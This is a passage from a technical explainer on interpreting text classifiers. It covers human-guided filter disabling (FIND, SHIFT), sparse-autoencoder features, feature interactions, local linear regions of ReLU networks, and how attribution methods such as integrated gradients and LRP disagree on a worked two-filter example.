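Even with exact weights, someone has to judge whether a filter detects something relevant. FIND tests whether ordinary people can do this. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained text CNNs with 30 filters, ten each for n-grams of two, three and four words. For each filter, they drew a word cloud of the n-grams that max-pooling had selected from the training texts, with higher-valued n-grams in larger type. For each cloud, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chose the class it seemed relevant to.

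If the workers' answer doesn't match the class that the output weights favour, FIND can disable the filter. It does this by multiplying the output weights, entry by entry, by a masking matrix *Q*:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

All entries of the mask *Q* start at 1. Setting a filter's column to 0 removes its contribution to every class. FIND then retrains the output layer on the original training data, with the filters and *Q* fixed. The final result isn't a pure ablation, because the remaining weights can adjust to the removal.

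In their first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether the workers' judgments had any relation to a filter's usefulness. They used very small training sets, 500 Yelp reviews and 100 Amazon product reviews in four categories, so that some filters would be poor. They ranked the filters by how well the workers' answers agreed with the output weights, and disabled them in groups of ten. The table shows macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal importance, averaged over three networks:

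| Filters disabled | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Top and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Top and bottom | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Disabling the filters that people rated highly hurt performance most, so the ratings are clearly informative about which filters matter. The evidence that people can improve the classifier is weaker. The gain of 0.011 on Yelp is much smaller than the variation between the three networks (a standard deviation of about 0.04), and on Amazon products even the ten lowest-rated filters were slightly useful.

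The second experiment dealt with gender bias. One classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and another had to detect abusive language. To measure bias, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women with the overall error rate, and added up the two gaps. Lower numbers mean less bias:

| Classifier | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives | Macro F1 |
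|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Workers' choices disabled | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| One annotator's choices disabled | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not, original | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Workers' choices disabled | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| One annotator's choices disabled | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers reduced the bias in the first classifier but increased it in the second. They had instructions not to treat gender words as a sign of either class, but many filters combined gender with something relevant, as in "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably judged that the first phrase was about surgeons and the second was abusive, so they kept those filters.

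Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every filter whose main n-grams included gender words. This reduced the bias in both classifiers, but for abusive language it meant disabling 18 of the 30 filters, and macro F1 fell by 0.04. The mask turns each filter on or off as a whole, so it can't remove a filter's response to "girls" and keep its response to "terrible".

The third experiment gives the strongest support for FIND. The researchers trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old internet newsgroups. Many of its filters for atheism had learned to detect the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion,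 where those names didn't help.

A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews gained much less, because most of its filters were already relevant. The workers objected to six filters, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews without being praise. Disabling the six raised macro F1 from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products.

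People were therefore most useful when a filter was plainly irrelevant, like one that detects names. They also judged what a phrase meant to them, which may differ from what it indicates in the data. These judgments also require a readable filter. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the first experiment on Yelp with an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and carries information forward, disabling the middle ten features did more damage than disabling the top ten. They suspect that the word clouds for these features didn't accurately show what the features responded to. The features were also redundant, since disabling 20 of the 30 never lowered macro F1 by more than 0.04.

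### Disabling features in language models

FIND needs people to look at every feature. The final vector of the smaller BERT model has 768 features, many with no clear meaning. Most later work therefore replaces these features with new ones for people to judge. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature in the dictionary stands for one concept.

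*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes SHIFT, a method that uses SAEs and closely resembles FIND. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could have learned either profession or gender. They found 67 SAE features that affected its predictions, inspected each one, and zeroed out the 55 they considered irrelevant.

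On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% overall and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Retraining after the removal brought overall accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried to judge individual neurons instead of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

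SHIFT's improvement is much clearer than FIND's, probably because SAE features separate gender from profession better than n-gram filters do. But the judges also differed. FIND used crowd workers, while SHIFT used researchers who had built the data set around gender and knew what to look for.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the features achieves:

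$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. For SHIFT before retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) both use this kind of test to compare ways of training SAEs. In the first, a probe trained to predict the unwanted signal selects the features to remove. This takes less work than asking people, but it requires labels for a bias that someone has already identified, whereas SHIFT doesn't need such labels. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use sparse linear regression to find the SAE features related to a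 prediction. This avoids the repeated interventions that other methods need, and they report comparable accuracy when they use the results to help a classifier cope with unfamiliar data.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, October 2026) uses a mask to remove features that are hard to understand, whereas the mask in FIND removes irrelevant ones. The classifier detects AI-generated text. Like Kim's network after the convolution, it takes the maximum of each SAE feature over the text and passes the results to a linear layer. A language model writes a short description of each feature, then predicts from the description how strongly the feature activates on other texts. The mask removes every feature for which these predictions are poor.

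How much the mask lowers F1 depends on the SAEs. With SAEs adapted to the task, F1 on one test set of unfamiliar texts was 92.2% both with and without the mask. With general-purpose SAEs, the mask lowered F1 on that set from 88.9% to 80.9%.

Dugan and colleagues also checked whether contributions predict the effect of editing the text. For each active feature, they had a language model rewrite the document to remove only what the feature's description mentioned. Ideally, the score would change by exactly the feature's contribution. For academic peer reviews, the rank correlation between the contribution and the score change was 0.69 to 0.81. For a broad collection of texts it was 0.36 to 0.62, and in some versions of the detector the score changed in the expected direction for only about 60% of features.

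The classifier is linear, so its contributions are exact and the mismatch must come from the step between text and features. Rewriting a document changed other features as well as the intended one, and some descriptions were too broad. Max-pooling probably adds to the mismatch, because a feature keeps most of its value if the rewriting misses a single strong occurrence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image classifier. Suppressing an SAE feature only where it was most active lowered the correct class's score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 when the feature was suppressed everywhere.

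SAE features can also be as mixed as CNN filters, especially when they activate weakly. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for examining the features of a BERT news classifier and tried it with five PhD students. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to people who "shuttled" between places. These strong and weak responses resemble the deliberate and accidental n-grams of text CNNs.

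The students also had trouble testing features on copied snippets. When they tested a snippet alone, the activation could change, because BERT's features, unlike a three-word filter, depend on the rest of the text. The tool ranks features by how often they occur with a given prediction or error. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that a feature caused the prediction or error.

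Even when people can tell what a feature responds to, they still have to decide whether the classifier should use it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an SAE feature that separated AI-generated from human text fairly well but responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts in the data set were more likely to end with a full stop. They considered this a flaw in the data and noted that an ordinary linear classifier on the same activations also revealed it.

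Dugan and colleagues found similar features in their peer review detector. One feature, which responds to double colons after bold headings, was active in 54,293 AI-generated reviews and only 11 human ones. They are less sure about removing such features. They argue that the formatting may be legitimate evidence if AI systems use it consistently, and that the people who run the detector should decide case by case.

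## What a hidden layer between features and scores does to contributions

With nonlinear decision layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. This makes the question of how each feature contributes to each class "significantly harder to answer", as Jacovi and colleagues note.

We can see this by adding a hidden layer to the two-filter classifier:

$$s = p_g - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g + p_n - 2)$$

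The ReLU unit is active only when the two filters' values add up to more than 2. Any excess over 2 then lowers the score by three times its size. For the review with "not good", where $p_g = 2$ and $p_n = 1$, the unit has the value 1 and the score is 2 − 3 = −1, the same as in the linear version. But the two classifiers react differently when we switch filters off:

| Filters switched on | Score, linear layer | Score, hidden layer |
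|---|---|---|
| "good" and "not" | −1 | −1 |
| Only "good" | 2 | 2 |
| Only "not" | −3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The linear classifier counts "not" as evidence of a complaint wherever it occurs, even in "I have not had it long", but the new classifier ignores it there because "good" is absent.

This is a more sensible way to treat negation, but neither filter now has a fixed effect. Switching off the "not" filter raises the score by 3 if the "good" filter is on and changes nothing if it is off. Switching on the "good" filter raises the score by 2 if the "not" filter is off, but lowers it from 0 to −1 if the "not" filter is on.

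The separate effects also no longer sum to the combined effect. Switching off only the "good" filter raises the full review's score by 1, and switching off only the "not" filter raises it by 3. That suggests contributions of −1 and −3, a total of −4. Yet switching off both filters raises the score by only 1.

### Computing an interaction

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) measures the interaction between two features as the effect of one when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. All other features keep their values.

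The effect of "good" is −1 when "not" is present and +2 when it is absent, so the interaction is −1 − 2 = −3. If we start from "not" instead, its effects are −3 and 0, and the interaction is again −3. Both calculations combine the same four scores:

$$I = s(\text{both}) - s(\text{good}) - s(\text{not}) + s(\text{neither}) = -1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -3$$

The score of −1 therefore consists of 2 from "good" alone, 0 from "not" alone and −3 from the pair. Nothing in the network determines how to divide the −3 between the two filters. The one-at-a-time ablations counted it in full for each filter, so they summed to −4. Shapley values split it equally by a fairness convention, and other attribution methods divide it differently.

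An interaction also depends on the baseline. With both filters at their averages from the linear example, 1 for "good" and 0.5 for "not", the hidden unit is inactive and the score is 1. Raising only "good" to 2 gives a score of 0.5, raising only "not" to 1 leaves the score at 1, and raising both gives −1. The interaction is therefore −1 − 0.5 − 1 + 1 = −1.5, half its earlier value.

The same subtraction works on networks with no n-gram filters. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) applied it to an LSTM trained on sentiment. For short phrases with a negation, it subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. The results clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". The LSTM had therefore learned something about negation that wasn't in its scores for the separate parts.

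Other interactions have little to do with negation. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) found that "both" strengthened the effect of "inspiring" in a sentiment model. It also found an interaction between "crisp" and the word "A" before it, which it attributed to "crisp" being at the beginning of the review. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes saturation in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Once a review contains several negative words, the output is near its limit, so another negative word can't lower it much further. The negative words therefore have positive interactions with one another, even though none of them changes the meaning of the rest. In another sentence, "a" and "good" had a negative interaction, but the paper could not tell whether the cause was saturation, an effect involving more than two words, or an odd pattern the model had learned.

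Finding all the interactions takes a lot of computation. A classifier with 150 pooled features has 11,175 pairs and 551,300 groups of three. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) averages the interaction of two text spans over all combinations of the other spans, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional span. To make this feasible, it considers only the spans near the two, which risks missing a distant word that matters.

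*SPEX* (2025) handles more than 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions are important, and it can fail if that is untrue. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces the computation further by using a pattern in language models, where a large group of interacting features usually contains smaller groups that also interact. The method hides parts of the input, trains decision trees to predict the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The features it selects influence the output over 20% more than features selected for their individual effects, so ignoring interactions can also make the choice of single features worse.

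### A formal sense of "harder"

Complexity theory gives a precise version of the remark by Jacovi and colleagues for the slightly different problem of finding the smallest set of features that determines the decision, whatever values the other features take.

In the two-filter example, suppose both filters range from 0 to 2. With the linear layer, the value of "not" is enough to determine the negative decision, because the score can't exceed 2 − 3 = −1 when $p_n = 1$. With the hidden layer, we need to know both values. If we knew only the value of "not", the score could still be +1, which happens when "good" has the value 1. If we knew only the value of "good", the score could be 2, which happens without "not".

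For a linear classifier, we can rank the features by importance and check whether the top few are sufficient to determine the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this takes polynomial time, so it stays practical as the number of features grows. For networks with hidden layers, even checking one proposed set is co-NP-complete. Finding the smallest set belongs to $\Sigma_2^p$, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

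In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to interactions between features rather than to nonlinearity. Some networks compute a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, so the features never interact, however nonlinear the curves are. For these networks, the number of checks needed to find the smallest set grows only in proportion to the number of features. The researchers prove that allowing interactions among small groups of features makes the problem as hard as it is for networks in general, even if the maximum group size is fixed.

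Under standard assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a shortcut that would make every network with hidden layers as easy to explain as a linear one. But Refaeli and colleagues also give methods that work well when the interacting groups overlap little, and anyone can check a two-filter classifier by hand.

### Linear again within each region

A hidden ReLU unit has only two states, however, and the classifier is linear in each of them. When the unit in the example is inactive, the score is just $p_g$. When it is active, the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged and we can multiply out the brackets:

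$$s = p_g - 3(p_g + p_n - 2) = -2p_g - 3p_n + 6$$

The classifier therefore has two local linear regions, each with its own weights and constant:

| | Unit inactive | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $p_g + p_n \leq 2$ | $p_g + p_n > 2$ |
| Weight of "good" | 1 | −2 |
| Weight of "not" | 0 | −3 |
| Constant | 0 | 6 |

The "not good" review is in the active region. Its score is −4 − 3 + 6 = −1, and the weight of "good" has changed sign.

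The active region also includes some reviews without "not", such as one with $p_g = 3$, because the hidden unit receives only the sum of the two values. That review's score is 0, lower than the score of 2 for a review with less praise. A single ReLU unit can only approximate the condition that "good" and "not" occur together, and this approximation fails when "good" is very strong.

We can derive the effective weights for any number of hidden units. In the notation used earlier, $W_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_1$ lead from the pooled features to the hidden units, and $W_2$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ lead from the hidden units to the class scores. An inactive unit adds nothing, and an active unit passes on its weighted sum. If $A$ is the set of active units for a given text, then

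$$s_k = b_{2,k} + \sum_{m \in A} W_{2,km}\Big(\sum_j W_{1,mj}\,p_j + b_{1,m}\Big)$$

Collecting the terms for each feature gives a linear formula with the weight and constant

$$\tilde{W}_{kj} = \sum_{m \in A} W_{2,km}\,W_{1,mj}, \qquad \tilde{b}_k = b_{2,k} + \sum_{m \in A} W_{2,km}\,b_{1,m}$$

To find a feature's weight in the class score, we multiply the weight from the feature to each active hidden unit by the weight from that unit to the class, and add up the products. The example has two active units, since we can write $p_g$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g)$. The feature "good" feeds into both, so its weight is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −2. The feature "not" feeds into only one, so its weight is 1 × (−3) = −3. The constant is (−2) × (−3) = 6.

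With several hidden layers, we follow every path from the feature to the class that runs only through active units, multiply the weights along each path and add the products. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for ReLUs and any other activation function made of straight pieces. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a product of weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero, and provides software, Aletheia, to compute it.

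### What the local weights leave out

Chu and colleagues call these explanations exact and consistent. They are exact because the local formula reproduces the network's score, but they are consistent only within a region, where every text gets the same weights. Two very similar texts can lie on opposite sides of a border between regions. With $p_g = 1.5$, raising $p_n$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the score only from 1.5 to 1.2, but it changes the weight of "good" from 1 to −2.

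A local weight is a slope, so it gives the effect of a small change in a feature, which can differ from the effect of removing the feature. In the "not good" review, reducing "good" from 2 to 0 raises the score by 1, not by the 4 calculated from the local weight of −2. The score rises by 2 as "good" falls from 2 to 1, where the hidden unit becomes inactive, and then drops by 1 as "good" falls from 1 to 0.

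The constant is also a problem because, unlike the bias of a linear layer, it depends on which hidden units are active, and therefore on the features. The 6 in the example appears only because "good" and "not" together passed the threshold. Gradient times input, which multiplies each local weight by its feature's value, gives the two filters −4 and −3 and leaves out the 6 that they jointly caused.

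Sudjianto and colleagues suggest comparing a feature's weights across regions. If the weights are large and all have the same sign, the feature pushes the score in one direction everywhere. Mixed signs can come from an interaction or from a single feature whose effect isn't a straight line. For example, in $s = p_g - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g - 2)$ the weight of "good" changes from 1 to −2 as before, but no other feature is involved. To tell the two cases apart, we have to vary the features together, as we did to calculate the interaction.

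### From thousands of regions to a few

Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, so *k* units allow at most $2^k$ regions (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*). Ten units allow 1,024 regions, and 30 allow more than a billion. One hidden layer can reach this maximum only if there are at least as many features as hidden units. With two features and 30 hidden units, the limit is 466.

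Hanin and Rolnick found in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that deep networks usually have far fewer regions than they could. They trained networks on images of digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the input space. Before training, the number of regions was about half the square of the number of hidden units, and it changed little during training. This finding doesn't carry over to a single hidden layer on top of many pooled features, though. By their formula for one layer, typical weights produce the full $2^k$ regions when there are at least as many features as units.

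Most of those regions contain no text, and Aletheia lists only the ones that contain training data. The list can still be very long. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on credit data from the company FICO. The network had 7,423 such regions for about 7,900 training cases, or almost one linear formula per case. An exact explanation that applies to only one applicant is of little use for understanding the model as a whole.

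They therefore merge regions in several steps:

1. Calculate the centre of each region from the training cases in it, and link each region to its nearest neighbours.
2. Repeatedly combine linked regions whose weights and constants are most alike, until a chosen number of groups remains.
3. Add any group with too few cases (fewer than 30, for example) to the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the data in each group.

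On the FICO data, merging left a single group. Over 100 repetitions, it left 1.55 groups on average, and the merged model had an average AUC of 0.805 on test data, compared with 0.800 for the original network, so the network's thousands of regions did not improve its AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The result was different for an artificial data set with two classes of points, arranged as one ring inside another. The network had 530 regions, and merging them into about nine lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. The vertical coordinate had a weight of 4.1 in one of the two largest groups and −3.5 in the other. The reversal makes sense, because moving up brings a point below the inner ring closer to it and takes a point above the ring farther away. Reversals also occur in real data. Sudjianto and colleagues merged the regions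 of a home loan default model into three groups, and found that a longer forecast period lowered the predicted risk for borrowers with poor credit and raised it for those with good credit.

The last step of the merging fits new models, so the merged weights describe a replacement for the network. They can show that a simpler classifier would do as well, but they are no longer the exact contributions in the original network.

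### The regions of a review classifier

Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, applied these ideas to a text CNN. They work at the bank Wells Fargo, which has to explain its models to regulators and customers. They trained the network on 20,000 Yelp reviews and tested it on 10,000, each set about half positive and half negative. The network had filters for one, two and three words, max-pooling and one hidden layer.

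They first varied the size of the network, trying 3 to 50 filters for each n-gram length and 10 to 50 hidden units. Accuracy rose considerably between 3 and 10 filters per length, rose less between 10 and 20, and then levelled off. The number of hidden units made no consistent difference. For the remaining experiments, they used 50 filters per length, 150 in all, and 30 hidden units.

This network had 621 regions and a test accuracy of 0.907. To reduce the number of regions, Zhao and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which favours small weights and pushes many to zero during training. The penalty worked best on the weights from the hidden units to the score. The formula for the effective weight suggests that this is because a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the score, whether or not it is active.

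A penalty of 0.01 reduced the number of regions to 25. Zhao and colleagues then looked for the penalty with the best validation results among those that left fewer than ten regions. They chose 1.2915, which left six regions and an accuracy of 0.9067. Three of the six contained only one test review each. The table shows the other three, and includes a test in which a single region's formula classifies all 10,000 reviews:

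| Region | Test reviews | Share of positive reviews | Accuracy within the region | Accuracy of its formula on all reviews | AUC of its formula on all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,755 | 43.5% | 81.9% | 90.67% | 0.970 |
| 2 | 2,957 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 68.58% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 2,285 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 81.20% | 0.967 |

The regions rank the filters in much the same order. Seven of the eight filters with the highest positive weights in region 1 are also among the top eight in region 2, and seven of the eight most negative filters in region 1 are among the top eight in region 3. The weights differ mainly in size. Filter 36 has a weight of 0.065 in region 1 and 0.030 in region 2, while filter 97 has −0.063 in region 1 and −0.035 in region 3.

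Aletheia merged all the regions into one. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a single linear layer could replace the hidden layer for this data set. They tested this by fitting a CNN with a linear output layer, which reached 90.84%.

The formula for region 1 classifies 90.67% of all reviews correctly, the same as the whole six-region network. The other two formulas are less accurate mostly because of their constants. All three have almost the same AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores and so isn't affected by a constant. The hidden layer seems to have mainly computed one weighted sum of the features and flattened it at both ends, so that further praise changed the score less once a review was clearly positive. This saturation creates interactions between filters without changing the predicted class.

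The differences in accuracy are too small to favour either design. The linear network got 17 more reviews right than the one with six regions, a difference smaller than chance variation on a test set of this size. Zhao and colleagues selected the six-region network for having few regions. The original network, with 621 regions, may have used more interactions, although its accuracy suggests that it didn't need them.

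Zhao and colleagues' explanations of individual reviews are less convincing. They define a filter's importance as its local weight, without multiplying by the filter's value, so all reviews in a region get the same ranking of filters. In the linear two-filter example, "not" would be the most important feature of every review, including reviews where its value is zero and so it contributes nothing.

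In the five most positive reviews in region 1, the top positive filter, filter 36, picked the words "seasonal", "night", "week", "evening" and "specials". The filter may have learned to link mentions of the reviewer's evening with good reviews, or its values for these words may have been low but still the highest in each review. Zhao and colleagues don't report the values, so we can't tell which. Filter 143, one of the most negative, picked "filet with cheese" from a bad review, which looks like another accidental n-gram.

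The weights from a filter to the hidden units also depend on the filter's scale. If we double the filter's own weights and bias and halve its weights to the hidden units, every score stays the same. The filter's importance, as Zhao and colleagues define it, falls by half, while the product of its value and its weight to a hidden unit does not change.

The ranking also omits the regions' constants, which matter most in regions 2 and 3. The network labelled every review in region 2 positive and every review in region 3 negative, so the region alone determines the class for more than half of the test reviews. The weights explain why one positive review scored slightly higher than another, but not why it was in the positive region, which depends on the hidden units and the features that activated them.

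Yelp sentiment may also be an unusually easy case, because most of the evidence is phrases that are good or bad by themselves. Li, Fung and Abusitta built an artificial data set in *On the Effectiveness of Interpretable Feedforward Neural Network* in which particular combinations of features determine the class. With ten classes, a linear classifier reached 87.5% accuracy and a network with hidden layers reached 97.8%. A merged linear model of that network would give readable contributions but leave out the combinations that define the classes.

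## Attribution methods that pass a score back through hidden layers

An attribution method divides a network's score for one text among the features, without replacing the network with a simpler one as merging regions does. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort these methods into four families. Gradient and backpropagation methods work backwards from the score through the layers. Path methods add up small changes in the score on the way from a baseline to the text. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the score changes. Shapley methods average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

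For the linear two-filter classifier, $s = p_g - 3p_n$, the main methods all agree. With a baseline of zero, they give +2 to the "good" filter and −3 to the "not" filter, the same contributions we read from the weights. They disagree once the classifier has a hidden unit:

$$s = p_g - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g + p_n - 2)$$

The "not good" review, with $p_g = 2$ and $p_n = 1$, has a score of −1, and the baseline has a score of 0. A complete method therefore has to give contributions that add up to −1:

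| Method | Family | "good" | "not" | Total | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradient | −4 | −3 | −7 | no |
| Basic relevance propagation | gradient | −4 | −3 | −7 | only if the bias gets a share |
| Integrated gradients | path | 0 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| Deletion of one feature | perturbation | −1 | −3 | −4 | no |
| Shapley values | Shapley | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | yes |

The methods can't even agree on whether "good" counted for or against the positive class.

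### Gradient times input

As we saw, gradient times input multiplies a feature's local weight, which is the gradient of the score with respect to that feature, by the feature's value:

$$\phi_j = p_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j}$$

In the linear classifier, the slopes are the weights, so the contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × (−3) = −3. In the nonlinear classifier, the hidden unit is active and the local weights are −2 and −3, so the contributions are 2 × (−2) = −4 and 1 × (−3) = −3.

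The total of −7 leaves out the region's constant of 6, which comes from the hidden unit's bias. A ReLU network without biases has no constant in any region, so its gradient-times-input contributions always add up to the score. Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient times input is complete only for linear models is therefore too strict.

The other problem is saturation. If a feature has already had its full effect, the slope of the score is close to zero and the feature seems irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The function rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input assigns the feature about 3% of its effect.

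### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, *R*. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its value:

$$R_j = \sum_m \frac{w_{mj}\,p_j}{\sum_i w_{mi}\,p_i + b_m}\,R_m$$

Here $w_{mj}$ is the weight from feature *j* to unit *m*, and $b_m$ is the unit's bias. In the linear classifier, the only unit is the output, whose value and relevance are both −1. The "good" filter receives a relevance of (2 / −1) × (−1) = 2, and the "not" filter receives (−3 / −1) × (−1) = −3.

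For the nonlinear classifier, we again write $p_g$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_g)$, so that there are two hidden units:

1. The hidden units have the values 2 and 1. They add 2 and −3 to the score, so these are their relevances.
2. The first unit has only "good" as an input and passes its 2 to that filter.
3. The second unit's value is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. It passes (2 / 1) × (−3) = −6 to "good", (1 / 1) × (−3) = −3 to "not" and (−2 / 1) × (−3) = +6 to its bias.

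The filters get −4 and −3, the same as with gradient times input. With this rule and ReLU units, the two methods always agree, because a hidden unit's relevance is its value times its gradient, and the rule then divides by that value, which cancels it. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases, but it also holds for networks with biases if the bias is kept in the denominator. They also list LRP as complete, which is true here only if we count the bias's +6.

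Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted LRP to text CNNs in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* and avoided this leftover by dividing each bias equally among the unit's inputs. In our example, splitting the −2 equally leaves "good" with 2 − 1 = 1 of the second unit's value and "not" with 1 − 1 = 0. The final contributions add up to the score, but they are −1 for "good" and 0 for "not", even though the score would not be negative without "not".

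Equal division can also give relevance to a feature that has no effect. Suppose the layer has a third filter whose weights are all zero. Its third of the bias is −2/3, so it receives a relevance of (−2/3) × (−3) = +2. Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules fail in this way. Completeness guarantees only the total, so a method can satisfy it and still divide the relevance unreasonably.

Arras and colleagues use LRP to trace relevance back to words. They assign all of a filter's relevance to the n-gram selected by max-pooling and divide it among the embedding values of the n-gram's words, with a small term added to keep the denominator away from zero. A word's relevance is the sum of the shares for its embedding values. Their networks sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics and had a linear output layer, so LRP reproduces the exact contributions from slot activations, apart from the shares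 of the biases and the small term.

Equal division works better here than the proportional rule of Cheng and colleagues. In the earlier example, the proportional rule gave the two words scores of 30 and −29, while equal division gives them 3.45 and −2.45.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the text with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the text. For a baseline $\mathbf{p}^0$, the contribution of feature *j* is

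$$\phi_j = (p_j - p_j^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial p_j}\big(\mathbf{p}^0 + \alpha(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{p}^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so averaging changes nothing and the contributions are again +2 and −3.

In the nonlinear classifier, the filters for "good" and "not" have the values 2α and α along the line. Their sum, 3α, exceeds 2 in the last third, where the hidden unit becomes active. The slope for "good" is 1 in the first two thirds and −2 in the last third, an average of 0. The slope for "not" is 0 and then −3, an average of −1. Multiplying these averages by the filters' values at the end of the line gives 2 × 0 = 0 for "good" and 1 × (−1) = −1 for "not".

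The method is complete because it adds up all the small changes in the score between the two ends of the line. In practice, software evaluates the slope at typically 20 to 300 points, according to Sarpong and Commey. Using only the end point gives gradient times input. Using the middle and the end gives −1 and −1.5, which add up to −2.5 instead of −1, so two points aren't enough.

The filter for "good" gets zero because it first raised the score by 4/3 and then lowered it by the same amount. The result depends on the baseline. If we start from the filters' averages, 1 for "good" and 0.5 for "not", the hidden unit is active for the last two thirds of the line. Both filters then get −1, and the total of −2 is the change from the baseline's score of 1. Sarpong and Commey add that the line may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where we can learn little from the network's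 slopes about how it treats real texts.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT gives the same result here without evaluating points along a line. It compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. The second hidden unit's input rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and its output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 1/3 for that unit. This gives 2 + 2 × (1/3) × (−3) = 0 for "good" and 1 × (1/3) × (−3) = −1 for "not". With one hidden layer, this version of DeepLIFT, called the Rescale rule, always matches integrated gradients on the pooled features, because the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along the line. With several hidden layers, the two methods can differ.

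### Deletion and Shapley values

Deletion compares the score with and without one feature:

$$\phi_j = s(\mathbf{p}) - s(\mathbf{p} \text{ with } p_j = 0)$$

This gives +2 and −3 in the linear classifier and the −1 and −3 we calculated earlier in the nonlinear one. The method isn't complete, because the total includes the −3 interaction twice.

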